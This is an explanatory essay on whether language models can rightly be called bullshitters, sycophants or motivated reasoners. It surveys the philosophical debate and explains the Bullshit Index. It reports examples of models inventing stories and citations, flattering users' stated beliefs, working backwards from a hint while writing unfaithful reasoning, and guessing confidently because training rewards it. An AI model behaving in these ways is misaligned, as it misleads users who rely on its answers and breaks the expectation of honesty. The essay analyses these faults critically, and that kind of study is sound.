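# Calling language models bullshitters and motivated reasoners: accuracy, responsibility and trust

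## What are epistemic vice labels, and why are they applied to language models?

An epistemic vice is a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that gets in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. Closed-mindedness and wishful thinking are standard examples. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists, philosophers and AI researchers have used words for such human faults to describe large language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's text. They write that models bullshit, flatter their users or engage in motivated reasoning. A vice label is a word of this kind applied to a model or its output. "Bullshit" is used here in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true.

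One wrong answer shows how much the choice of word can matter. In October 2023 the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) gave ChatGPT a prompt about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. ChatGPT replied with an invented story in which Major stepped too close to the edge, fell in, came up soaked and smiling in front of the photographers, and often made light of it in later interviews.

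Someone who calls this an error has said almost nothing about its cause. Weather forecasts contain errors too, and the usual remedy is better data or a check before publication. "Hallucination" is a medical term for a failure of perception, so it suggests a malfunction that engineers should find and fix, and that could happen without anyone behaving badly. Lying is a much more serious accusation. Liars know the truth and steer their hearers away from it, so the model itself would be to blame, and the remedy would be to make it honest or stop listening to it. If the story is bullshit, the model wasn't hiding the truth, because it composed the answer in a way that didn't depend on whether Major fell in. The remedy is then to change how the system works, and suspicion shifts to the people who built it that way. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense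 of accuracy. On this reading, the trouble began with a prompt that mentioned a fall and with training that had rewarded agreeable answers.

Some of these descriptions can apply to the same answer; a sycophantic answer, for example, may also be bullshit. Others conflict, and Frankfurt thought that nobody could lie and bullshit at the same time. Choosing between conflicting descriptions requires knowing something about how the answer was produced.

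### How a model produces an answer

A large language model begins as a predictor of text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at guessing the next word (strictly, the next "token", which can be part of a word). To write, the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Fisher's example, the next word after "The dog barks at the" might be "cat" or "postman", and a random element chooses between them. The resulting sentences are often true because true sentences are often the common ones. The training text puts the capital of France in Paris far more often than in Berlin. Where the training text says little about a subject, the model still produces likely-sounding words, which is how the foliage and onlookers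 were added to the pond.

Normal Tech's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, a December 2022 post by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the label fits because models learn to produce "plausible text, not true statements". But the post also mentions that when researchers asked a model to judge its own proposed answers, it did far better than chance. Some ability to tell true from false therefore seems to develop as models learn to sound convincing.

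A raw predictor makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers use these judgments to train a second model to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This process rewards accuracy only to the extent that raters notice and prefer it. If raters like hearing their own opinions repeated, the process rewards that too, so one would expect sycophancy.

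Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps before or alongside the answer. Developers often train these models on mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the result, and many chatbots can search the web. The 2022 picture of a system whose training has no connection to the truth is therefore at least partly out of date. But a chain of thought may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what actually produced the answer. If the steps all point to one conclusion, a reader may also suspect motivated reasoning, which is reasoning that favours whatever supports a conclusion fixed in advance.

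### What makes a fault a vice

Many things can keep a person from gaining knowledge without being vices. Crerar (2018), in *Bad Judgement*, gives bad eyesight and weakness at mental arithmetic as examples. Closed-mindedness and laziness hinder inquiry too, but they also make us think less of the person. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes vices from other hindrances.

In *Vices of the Mind*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Quassim Cassam defines epistemic vices mainly by their consequences. He says they are personal intellectual failings that systematically, though not invariably, obstruct the gaining, keeping or sharing of knowledge, and he calls this view obstructivism. The failing can be a character trait such as closed-mindedness, a way of thinking such as wishful thinking, or an attitude. His example of an attitude is "epistemic insouciance", not caring whether one's assertions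 have any basis in reality, which he finds in a number of prominent pro-Brexit politicians. To count as a vice, a failing must also reflect badly on the person who has it, and others must be able to properly blame or criticise the person for it.

Tanesini (2018), in *Epistemic Vice and Motivation*, argues that every intellectual character vice involves a motive to oppose or avoid something epistemically good in itself, and that this motive is not just a means to some further end. Such a motive would explain why vices are bad, how they differ from one another and how they differ from mere incapacity. But some people seem vicious without it. Crerar's example is Oblomov, the hero of Goncharov's novel, who lies on his sofa because nothing, including finding things out, seems worth the effort. Another example is an imagined Galileo who loves the truth but is too arrogant to listen to anyone. Tanesini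 replies that Oblomov is averse to intellectual effort, which explains his indifference to truth, and that Galileo dismisses his critics because he wants to preserve his sense of superiority. Without some such motive, Galileo's misjudgment of his critics would be a mistake rather than a vice.

The reply to the Galileo case is more convincing than the reply about laziness, because laziness does sometimes seem to be a plain absence of interest. Crerar concludes that a vice can be either a disposition to pursue bad ends or an entrenched pattern of bad judgement in someone whose ends are good.

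Heather Battaly allows for both approaches in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* (2018). She calls a cognitive disposition an effects-vice if it produces mostly bad epistemic effects or blocks good ones, whatever the character behind it. Responsibilist-vices and personalist-vices both involve bad motives and values. The person deserves blame for them in a responsibilist-vice but not in a personalist-vice, as with an indoctrinated member of the Hitler Youth.

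Whether a language model has an epistemic vice depends partly on which account of vice one adopts. A steady tendency to invent events looks like a candidate for an effects-vice. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, quoted in Battaly's *Attacking Character* (2010), attributes the corresponding virtues to anything with a function, "natural or artificial". Tanesini requires much more. She counts Oblomov's indifference as vicious because an aversion lies behind it, and on her account a system that merely lacked any concern for truth would have no character vice. (Whether a vice must also be blameworthy is a separate dispute.) Meehan's *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World* (2024) draws on work that attributes epistemic vices to collectives, including educational institutions and prisons. A critic could likewise attribute the vice to the company that trains a model.

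### Acts, traits and texts

People who argue over these words are often talking about different things. "Bullshit" can mean a piece of text or the act of producing it, while "bullshitter" usually means someone with a lasting disposition to produce it. Fisher distinguishes the act from the text and notes that philosophers have not settled whether each always comes with the other. Cassam distinguishes the text from the trait, and told Marshall that bullshit is the product of a vice and not itself a vice. Battaly observes that a person can perform a single closed-minded act without having a closed-minded disposition.

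Each needs its own evidence. A critic can check the text of the pond story against the historical record. Calling ChatGPT's reply an act of bullshitting requires knowing something about the process that produced it, because even careful speakers make mistakes, and a bullshitter can be right by luck. Evidence of a trait has to come from many answers, preferably to varied questions.

Fisher's follow-up illustrates the difficulty. In November 2023, exactly the same prompt produced the reply that no such incident was on record and that the user might be misremembering. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had begun to check its possible outputs for truth, though she did not claim to know what had caused the change. She was right to be cautious, because two replies a month apart from a system whose output is partly random cannot show whether its disposition changed or the replies differed by chance.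 ChatGPT is also a product whose underlying model OpenAI replaces from time to time, so a trait of one year's model may be missing from the next.

### From "hallucination" to "motivated reasoning"

In *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu trace the term "hallucination" to 1980s technical writing on language processing and image enhancement. By the spring of 2023 it was the usual name for confident model output that is false or unsupported, and AI companies had put it in the warnings on their websites.

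The bullshit label appeared within days of ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor used it, and so did Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, who called AI "a consummate bullshitter, and I mean that in a technical sense". He gave the example of asking how we know that dinosaurs had a civilisation and getting a convincing set of made-up facts. Fisher, who quotes the passage, points out that it conflates the act of bullshitting with the text produced. Kenan Malik's *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine* (2022) includes a column that ran in the *Observer* on 11 December under a headline about ChatGPT's "fluent bullshit". The next month, Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023) applied Frankfurt's term after ChatGPT credited the post's writer with publications that did not exist.

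Bergstrom and Ogbunu gave the fullest of these early arguments. They objected to "hallucination" because it implies perception, and a language model perceives nothing. They thought "confabulation" came closer, since in psychiatry it means filling a gap in memory with a false recollection that one does not know to be false. But they chose "bullshit" because the other two words describe a malfunction. When ChatGPT put the population of Mars at 2.5 billion, it was working as designed, by offering something plausible whether or not it had information to go on. Some people still preferred "confabulation", though there was some confusion about its meaning. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten took it to require knowing the right answer and choosing to give another, which is nearly the reverse of the psychiatric sense.

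The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defended the label at length in a 2024 journal article, "ChatGPT is bullshit". Pantsar and Fabry (2024) disagreed in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*. They class hallucination, confabulation and bullshitting together as "mental metaphors", and argue that none of them improves our understanding of why chatbots get facts wrong.

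Researchers at AI companies were meanwhile adding their own terms. This use of "sycophancy" dates from December 2022, the month of the first bullshit posts, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to models that answer subjective questions in a way that flatters the user's stated beliefs. A few months later, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) brought the term to a wider readership in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, along with "sandbagging", which then meant that a model endorses common misconceptions more readily when the user seems less educated. "Motivated reasoning" followed once models wrote out their reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used it to describe how their model Claude, given a hint about the answer to a mathematics problem, worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

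Like the commentators' terms, these laboratory terms are borrowed from descriptions of people, but researchers use them more narrowly. An experimenter can change the user's stated opinion, or add a hint, and count how often the model's answers shift. This count is evidence about the model's disposition, which a single transcript cannot provide.

### Accuracy, responsibility and trust

Hicks and colleagues say the label is accurate, and Pantsar and Fabry disagree. Its accuracy may differ depending on whether it is applied to a text, an act or a trait, and may depend on whether something needs a mind capable of caring to count as indifferent. It also depends on evidence about models, which has grown a good deal since 2022.

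When a language model is called a bullshitter, responsibility could fall on the system, the developer that trained it, the deployer that offers it to the public or the user who relies on it. Bergstrom and Ogbunu keep the word bullshit but attribute the intention behind it to the creators, who design a system to impress without taking care that it tells the truth. The linguist Mark Liberman reached a similar view in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, where he called the output "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". One of his readers objected that sellers who misrepresent a product are liars, not bullshitters, and another thought the deception lay with readers who fool themselves about what the machine is doing. Hicks and colleagues later addressed blame in a Scientific American article for a general audience, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, which includes the case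 of a lawyer whose research for a brief relied on ChatGPT and turned up citations to cases that did not exist.

Battaly explains how an epistemic vice label should affect our trust in a person. If a doctor reached a diagnosis dogmatically, her patients should not believe it solely on her say-so, but they may not conclude that it is false, and they should still judge any argument she offers on its merits. Applied to a chatbot, this would mean checking its answers without assuming they are wrong. People may not respond to the labels this way, however. Bergstrom and Ogbunu feared that talk of hallucination encourages the belief that AI works much as a brain does, which might raise people's opinion of a model even though the word describes a fault. Willison knowingly accepted a similar risk. He agreed that models have no intentions but still wanted the public to hear that "ChatGPT will lie to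 you", because he expected new users to heed a blunt warning and lose patience with a more accurate explanation.

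## Can a system without intentions bullshit?

Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit", published in 1986 and reissued as a book in 2005, describes a way people talk that is neither honest nor quite lying. Fisher, following a summary by the philosopher Andreas Stokke, sets out Frankfurt's view as four conditions. A bullshitter is indifferent (1) to whether what she says is true and (2) to what her audience ends up believing about it, but (3) she does intend to deceive them about the fact that she is bullshitting. Bullshitting is also (4) incompatible with lying.

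Fisher gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a crowd that the people make their town wonderful. He hasn't considered whether this is true (the town may owe everything to its natural resources), and he doesn't mind whether the crowd believes it, as long as they think he is sincere. Frankfurt wrote that the bullshitter, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth, "pays no attention to it at all". He therefore thought bullshit was a greater enemy of truth than lies.

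Most of this concerns the speaker's state of mind, and a language model may not have one. But philosophers were disputing the conditions for bullshitting long before chatbots existed. Some define it as speaking without adequate evidence, others as indifference to inquiry or too little concern for the audience. The intent to deceive, which a machine seems least likely to have, has been an especially unpopular condition. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit*, an article on the human kind, observes that Stokke and his fellow philosopher Don Fallis leave it out "like many others", although Frankfurt considered it the one indispensable mark of the bullshitter.

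### The argument of "ChatGPT is bullshit"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater note that Frankfurt mostly describes bullshit by what it lacks, such as conviction or concern about the truth, and only sometimes adds that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is doing. Some of Frankfurt's own examples don't fit that further claim. Fania Pascal told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over, but she was surely not trying to deceive him about whether she knew how such a dog feels. Marlboro advertisements associated smokers with brave cowboys, but the advertisers were hardly pretending to believe in that association.

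Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit otherwise.

They then argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is what its developers designed it to do, which is to continue a text in a convincingly human way. That is a different aim from conveying truths. Its answers will still be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely continuations. But the same goes for human bullshitters, whose talk convinces partly because some of it is true.

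The first half of this argument would also apply to a rock, which has no intentions either, and Hicks and colleagues recognise that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They answer that a rock produces no text, and that books contain text, and sometimes bullshit, but don't produce it. ChatGPT, they argue, generates sentences that most philosophers regard as meaningful, appears to make statements independently of its designers and users, and is designed in a way that makes it effective at bullshit, unlike a pen. This answer is reasonable, but it means that a lack of concern for truth makes something a bullshitter only if people built it to produce convincing statements. Much of the argument therefore depends on a factual claim about design, which could stop being true as designs change.

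The case for hard bullshit is more speculative. Hicks and colleagues compare ChatGPT's development to artificial selection, the way breeders shape animals. Naturalistic philosophers of mind have long thought that selection can give a thing goals of a sort, because it explains what the thing is for. If ChatGPT has acquired intentions in this way, they argue, it intends to present itself as a normal conversation partner with beliefs and purposes. It would then be trying to deceive people about what it is doing, which Frankfurt required for bullshit.

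Hicks and colleagues also appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so helps to predict what it will do. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT wants to tell the truth will predict its behaviour badly. If they think it is hallucinating, they will try to correct its inputs, which Hicks and colleagues say has had little success. The paper claims that treating ChatGPT as a hard bullshitter makes it easier to see when it will go wrong.

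Hicks and colleagues admit that ChatGPT intends to deceive in a sense that is "perhaps not literal", and that their argument relies on controversial views about minds. The argument also fits badly with their claim that cigarette advertisers weren't hiding their agenda, since everyone knows what an advertisement is for. Most people who open ChatGPT know that they are typing to a program, so by the same reasoning its output to them would be soft bullshit at most. Hard bullshit is easier to find when a student hands in a generated essay and hopes the marker will take it for the work of an attentive person, but in that case the student is the one who intends to mislead. Hicks and colleagues allow for this by calling ChatGPT a "bullshit machine" even if it is not itself a hard bullshitter.

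### The quarrel over "hallucination"

Times Higher Education's *Blind faith tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* reports that the article was read more than 400,000 times within weeks of publication, far more than is usual for a philosophy paper. Much of its appeal lay in the proposal to stop saying "hallucination". Hicks and colleagues object, as Bergstrom and Ogbunu do, that the word implies perception. They also argue that nothing unusual happens inside the model when an answer is false, because it predicts the next token in the same way whether it is naming the capital of France or inventing a court case. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" both suggest a system that normally tries to be accurate and occasionally fails. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT never tries to be accurate, and they conclude that it is bullshitting even when it is right.

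That conclusion doesn't follow merely from the process being the same. A computer model of the weather runs the same calculations whether its forecast turns out right or wrong, and nobody thinks its correct forecasts are bullshit, because meteorologists built and tuned it to match the weather. A true answer from ChatGPT would be bullshit because ChatGPT supposedly wasn't tuned to match the facts, so this argument also depends on how the system was designed. The sameness of the process is still a reason not to use "hallucination" to mean a rare malfunction.

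But engineers don't always mean that. In the talk *Output first* (2026), Jeremy Wyatt quotes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI uses "hallucinations" for cases "where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true". This definition picks out a class of wrong answers, without reference to perception or any inner process. In the same statement, OpenAI blames standard training and evaluation, which "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". So OpenAI kept the medical word but gave an explanation that sounds much more like bluffing than like seeing things.

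Pantsar and Fabry doubt that replacing "hallucinating" with "bullshitting" gains anything. They draw on conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that people understand an unfamiliar subject by borrowing structure from a familiar one (the source). In their view, the human mind is the wrong source for understanding chatbot mistakes, and bullshitting is as much a feature of human minds as hallucinating is. Hicks and colleagues would reply that soft bullshit requires only that a certain attitude be absent, and that a mindless thing meets this condition. This reply works only if a mindless thing can make an utterance.

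### Does bullshitting need a speaker?

Fisher agrees that the behaviour of language models resembles human bullshitting, but thinks that Hicks and colleagues have applied Frankfurt's account too directly. She grants them a purely negative reading of indifference, setting aside the objection that indifference is a positive attitude, a kind of not caring that only something with a mind can have. Her main objection rests on the usual view of speech, that a speaker says something only by having the right intentions. The wind in the trees may sound exactly like "shhh", but it isn't asking for quiet. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it says nothing, and so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

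The objection damages the half of Hicks and colleagues' argument by cases that looked safest. They argued that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it trivially has no concern for truth. But if it has no intentions, it also isn't the kind of speaker their definition of bullshit requires. Their fallback is that we can talk of the outputs as expressing propositions even if, strictly, the outputs are meaningless. Fisher likewise accepts a thin sense in which a model's sentences "say" whatever English conventions make them mean. But giving the sentences content doesn't make the model a speaker who performs the act of bullshitting.

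Her solution is a new definition for machines. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt by issuing propositional content that it has not assessed for truth or falsity. "Issuing propositional content" replaces "saying something", and an output has such content because it serves as an answer in a conversation and the designers built the system to produce such answers. Requests for fiction don't count, since the user isn't looking for facts. Fisher looks for a verification procedure instead of an attitude towards truth, meaning anything that lets information for or against the content affect whether the system issues it.

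The story about John Major and the pond meets this definition if, as Fisher supposes, ChatGPT was generating likely words without any check. She suggests that ChatGPT had begun checking by the following month, but mostly withdraws this in a footnote because other users were still getting false stories from the same or similar prompts. She concludes that language models can bullshit but don't have to, which requires only that a system could avoid it. A system could compare a draft with online sources before showing it, and remove or flag whatever doesn't match. It could also recognise a factual question and pass it to different software. Fisher thinks ChatGPT stops bullshitting when it sends a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that calculates the answer from their coordinates.

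Hicks and colleagues had considered the same remedies and reached the opposite conclusion. They point out that a model composes its database query by predicting what such a query would look like, and that it may send the wrong query or misread the result. In their view, the model uses the database to make its responses more convincing and isn't trying to pass on what the database contains. Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word bullshit to describe AI's flaws* reports that fetching documents before answering has reduced false answers in many contexts but hasn't eliminated them.

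Fisher knows about the failures, but she thinks a check that fails still counts as a check. She doesn't require good sources either, since people who repeat what they read in an unreliable newspaper are misinformed but not bullshitting. She even allows that a perverse system that assessed its answers and released only the false ones wouldn't be bullshitting, because it would be doing something closer to lying. Her argument is the stronger one here, at least if bullshit is supposed to differ from error. But knowing that a chatbot isn't bullshitting helps us very little in deciding whether to believe it.

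The definition also seems too broad. Someone who answers "Paris" from memory doesn't check the answer before speaking, but we don't call it bullshit, because they learned the fact in a way that was responsive to the truth. If earlier learning can excuse a person, it isn't obvious why training could never excuse a model. Some assessment may also occur inside the network as it generates an answer. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing models' claims with signs of what they believe, as with the Bullshit Index.

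### Motive and function

Tigard (2025) argues in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* that anyone who wants to call bullshit on an AI program must understand how language models function and what they produce, and must also be able to recognise bullshit. The second requirement is easier to overlook, because a critic can describe the technology correctly and still be wrong about what Frankfurt's concept covers.

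The political theorist Andrew Routledge thinks that Hicks and colleagues fail on both counts. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) says that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan either missed the original argument or answered only part of it, and offers a rebuttal on the argument's own terms. It also claims that the word "bullshit" does harm in education. His shorter piece for general readers, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), begins with motive. On Routledge's reading of Frankfurt, bullshit is dangerous because the bullshitter pursues an ulterior end without regard for truth. An actor rehearsing a script and someone singing a song are also indifferent to whether their words are true, but they aren't bullshitting. Routledge argues that chatbots aren't either, because they have no ulterior motive.

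Frankfurt offers support for this. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* quotes him as saying that bullshitters want to manipulate the opinions and attitudes of the people they address. Even so, the actor is a poor comparison for a chatbot, because nobody in the theatre takes the lines as information about the world, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about a former prime minister will probably take the reply that way. The actor case does refute a definition that covers "any utterance", as the one given by Hicks and colleagues does on its face, but it doesn't refute a narrower one. Wyatt suggests reading "utterance" as "assertion", because questions are neither true nor false and would otherwise all be bullshit. Fisher's restriction to fact-seeking prompts has much the same effect.

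Whether bullshit also needs a motive is harder to settle. Hicks and colleagues argue that the dangers Frankfurt feared arise just as much from someone who talks for the sake of talking, with no hidden agenda. If the damage to listeners is what matters, they are right and bullshit needs no motive. But Routledge has a point if the word is meant to express moral disapproval of the speaker, because without a motive there is little to disapprove of.

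Routledge's other objection is that it is misleading to call a language model indifferent to truth, because the technology can track truth by tracking likelihood. A compass needle responds to the earth's magnetic field, but travellers can use it to find geographic north because the two roughly line up. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the quality of the training data and of the later fine-tuning.

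One reader of the article objected that a compass becomes more erratic closer to the pole, but this improves the analogy. Likely text is usually true when the subject is Shakespeare, and much less reliably so when it is a person or event about which little has been written. A model's prose can be just as smooth in both cases. A traveller near the pole may notice the needle swing, but a chatbot's user may see no sign that an answer is unreliable.

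The journal article connects this dispute with philosophical theories of function, which show how much Hicks and colleagues assumed when they said that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. By this test, a language model's function is whatever effect led training to keep its internal numbers and discard others. In the first stage of training, that effect is successful prediction of text. Later stages select for other things, including the approval of human raters, so a model may have more than one function.

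Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, in a 2010 book on technical artefacts, tie functions to plans for use. Roughly, a tool's function is what it contributes to a plan that its designers worked out and passed on to users, provided there is good reason to believe the plan will succeed. On this approach, the details of training matter less. If a company offers a chatbot to answer questions, and has good reason to think it can, then answering correctly is part of its function. A false answer would be a failure to perform that function, which is closer to what "hallucination" suggests than to what "bullshit" does. If the company has no such reason, it is more natural to complain that it has misdescribed its product.

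### Judging the text instead

In a 2025 reply to Hicks and colleagues, Gunkel and Coghlan agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but they propose to identify it from the text alone, without considering the speaker. Wyatt sets out their reasons. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so indifference to truth can't explain why some of their answers are still bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan explain it by flaws in the answers, such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity". They also think comparing models to human bullshitters makes models look too human, because people who don't care whether a remark is true are at least capable of caring, and it is highly contentious whether models have that capacity.

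Their remaining reason is that a useful label should apply to some outputs and not to others. In one of Wyatt's two examples, a user asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a topic in philosophy, and it lists five that don't exist. In the other, Claude reads a draft paper as a stern referee would and finds real flaws that its author had missed. It is natural to call the list bullshit and odd to call the referee report bullshit, but the view of Hicks and colleagues implies that both are. Wyatt grants that none of these reasons is decisive, since a better account of the process might avoid the same problems. Fisher's account already avoids them in part, because it doesn't apply the label to answers that have been checked.

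The idea of starting from the text is older than chatbots. In a 2002 reply to Frankfurt, the philosopher G. A. Cohen focused on unclarifiable text, which he associated with French Marxists, and Frankfurt conceded that this was bullshit too. Cohen said that on such a view "the shit wears the trousers", meaning that the text, rather than the speaker's state of mind, determines what counts as bullshit. His definition doesn't work for chatbots, though, because the pond story is perfectly clear and its only serious fault is that it's false.

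Florian Cova's 2024 account is better suited to such cases. On this account, an assertion is bullshit if it looks like an interesting contribution to some inquiry but would prove much less interesting to a minimally competent person who inspected it closely. An interesting contribution answers a question that matters to the inquirers, in a surprising or illuminating way. Close inspection means working out what the assertion means and consulting easily accessible information about whether it is true, or at least reasonably supported. In one of Cova's examples, a visitor to Nice is told that a dish on a pompous restaurant menu is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", orders it and gets sardines in oil. The name isn't false, and an experienced diner might even guess the contents from it, but Cova thinks it is bullshit because it seems to offer much more than it does.

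The five invented articles fail this test because a quick search exposes them. But a fabrication about a subject with no accessible records would pass, so it wouldn't count as bullshit. That is awkward when the test is applied to chatbots, because their inventions are most dangerous when they are hardest to check.

On Wyatt's simpler account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it fails to further any of the inquiry's aims. Fabricated, inaccurate, trivial, vague or irrelevant assertions are more likely to fail in this way. Wyatt calls a process "bullshit-conducive" if it produces bullshit more often than not, and says that anything running such a process is bullshitting. Whether something is a bullshitter therefore depends on the context. Suppose someone asks for the birth year of Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson. A model that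 learned only from recent medical articles and was trained never to decline a question is disposed to produce bullshit here, but one that learned from a large collection on early American history and answers only when it has the information is not.

This approach lets readers identify bullshit by checking the answer, even if they know nothing about the model's inner workings and philosophers still disagree about machine minds. It also suits the study of large bodies of text. In *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) propose that chatbots play a "language game" of bullshit (Wittgenstein's term for a way of using words within some activity) and study it with statistical text analysis. Such analysis can detect a style of writing, but a plainly worded falsehood may not have a distinctive style.

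Dropping the speaker also loses much of what Frankfurt was trying to distinguish. A careful doctor's honest misdiagnosis is bullshit by Wyatt's definition if it helps nobody. A successful lie usually is too, although Frankfurt took lying and bullshitting to exclude each other. The definition also doesn't remove the speaker completely, because an assertion has to be "offered" as a contribution, and someone or something has to offer it. When a chatbot answers a question, we could say that the model offers the answer or that the company does so through the model, and this choice brings back the disagreements the approach was supposed to avoid.

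The bigger loss is the warning that Hicks and colleagues wanted to give. They called even true answers bullshit so that people would be wary before knowing which answers are true. A label for bad outputs can't serve that purpose, because users have to check an answer before they know whether the label applies. Wyatt's account of bullshit-conducive processes restores part of the warning, but it requires a process to produce bullshit "more often than not", which is a high threshold. A chatbot that invented one reference in five could seriously harm scholarship and still fall below it. Whether a process meets the threshold also depends on how it is described. "Answering questions" may rarely produce bullshit, while "answering questions about obscure people without looking anything up" usually does, and the same reply can be an instance of both.

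### Likely text and correct answers

All the arguments from design assume that developers build language models only to produce likely or convincing text. Hicks and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models are "not designed to represent the world at all". This was already too simple a description of ChatGPT, which had been trained on human ratings, because some raters notice errors. It is plainly wrong about a model whose developers reward it for correct answers. Hicks and colleagues did mention OpenAI's plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning, but doubted that these would completely solve the problem. They also wondered whether the result would still be a large language model or "some broader form of AI", though companies now sell such systems as large language models.

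With this change, the argument for hard bullshit counts against its own conclusion. If selecting a model for humanlike text can give it something like an intention to seem human, then selecting it for correct answers can give it something like an intention to be correct. Accepting the first inference but not the second requires a further reason. Even if the model aimed at truth only as a means to reward, it would not be indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, just as a quiz contestant who cares only about the prize money still cares which answers are right.

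*The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, a rebuttal to academic critics of AI, goes too far in the other direction when it calls generative AI "accuracy-driven". Rewards for correct answers can encourage bluffing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank, however small *p* is. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, the average becomes *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), and guessing is better only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 75% with a penalty of three. A model trained without any penalty learns to give right answers, but not to show when it is unsure.

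OpenAI described this fault in 2025, and it is not quite the same as the one Frankfurt described. A student who guesses in an exam deceives nobody because everyone knows the rules, but a chatbot's user sees a confident sentence and can't tell that it was a guess. Such an answer still counts as bullshit under the rival definition, which is speaking without adequate evidence, even though the model's training was directed at truth.

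Hicks and colleagues restated their position in Scientific American in July 2024, before Fisher and later critics replied, and do not seem to have published an answer to any of them. They could fairly say that automatic checking covers only some subjects. A program can verify a sum or run code, but it can't easily verify an anecdote about a politician, and a human rater may not bother to. If the training text also contains little about the subject and the model answers without searching, its developers have done little to make the truth affect its answer. Hicks and colleagues' description of ChatGPT may still be close to correct for answers of that kind.

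## Can a model's indifference to truth be measured?

If speakers are indifferent to the truth, their claims shouldn't depend on what they believe. Researchers can roughly test this on a language model by asking it thousands of questions and reading off the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a score called the Bullshit Index. Bergstrom and Ogbunu had attributed the intention behind a chatbot's bullshit to its designers. Liang and colleagues instead refer to the model's own "effective belief", meaning how it represents the facts internally, and its "effective intent", meaning the outcome it prioritizes. The index uses only effective belief, so accepting the score doesn't require deciding whether machines have minds.

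### The Bullshit Index

For each statement, the researchers record two numbers. The belief *p*, between 0 and 1, is the probability the model gives to the statement being true. They obtain it by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of its reply. The claim *y* is 1 if the model told the user that the statement was true and 0 if it said the statement was false. The index is then

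BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for cases where one of the two quantities takes only two values:

*r* = (mean *p* where *y* = 1, minus mean *p* where *y* = 0) ÷ *σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the beliefs and *q* is the share of statements the model claimed were true. A score near 0 means the claims follow the beliefs closely, and a score near 1 means the two are almost unrelated.

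Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.35. Its score depends on what it tells the user:

| Claims | Mean belief where it said "true" | Mean belief where it said "false" | *r* | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
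| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | none | undefined | undefined |

A model that makes the first set of claims is sincere, and one that makes the second is close to indifferent. A model that makes the third is lying systematically, since it asserts exactly what it disbelieves. It gets the same low score as a sincere model because the index ignores the sign of *r*. Liang and colleagues intend this because, as Frankfurt said, a liar's claims depend on the truth as much as an honest person's do. The sign of *r* distinguishes the two.

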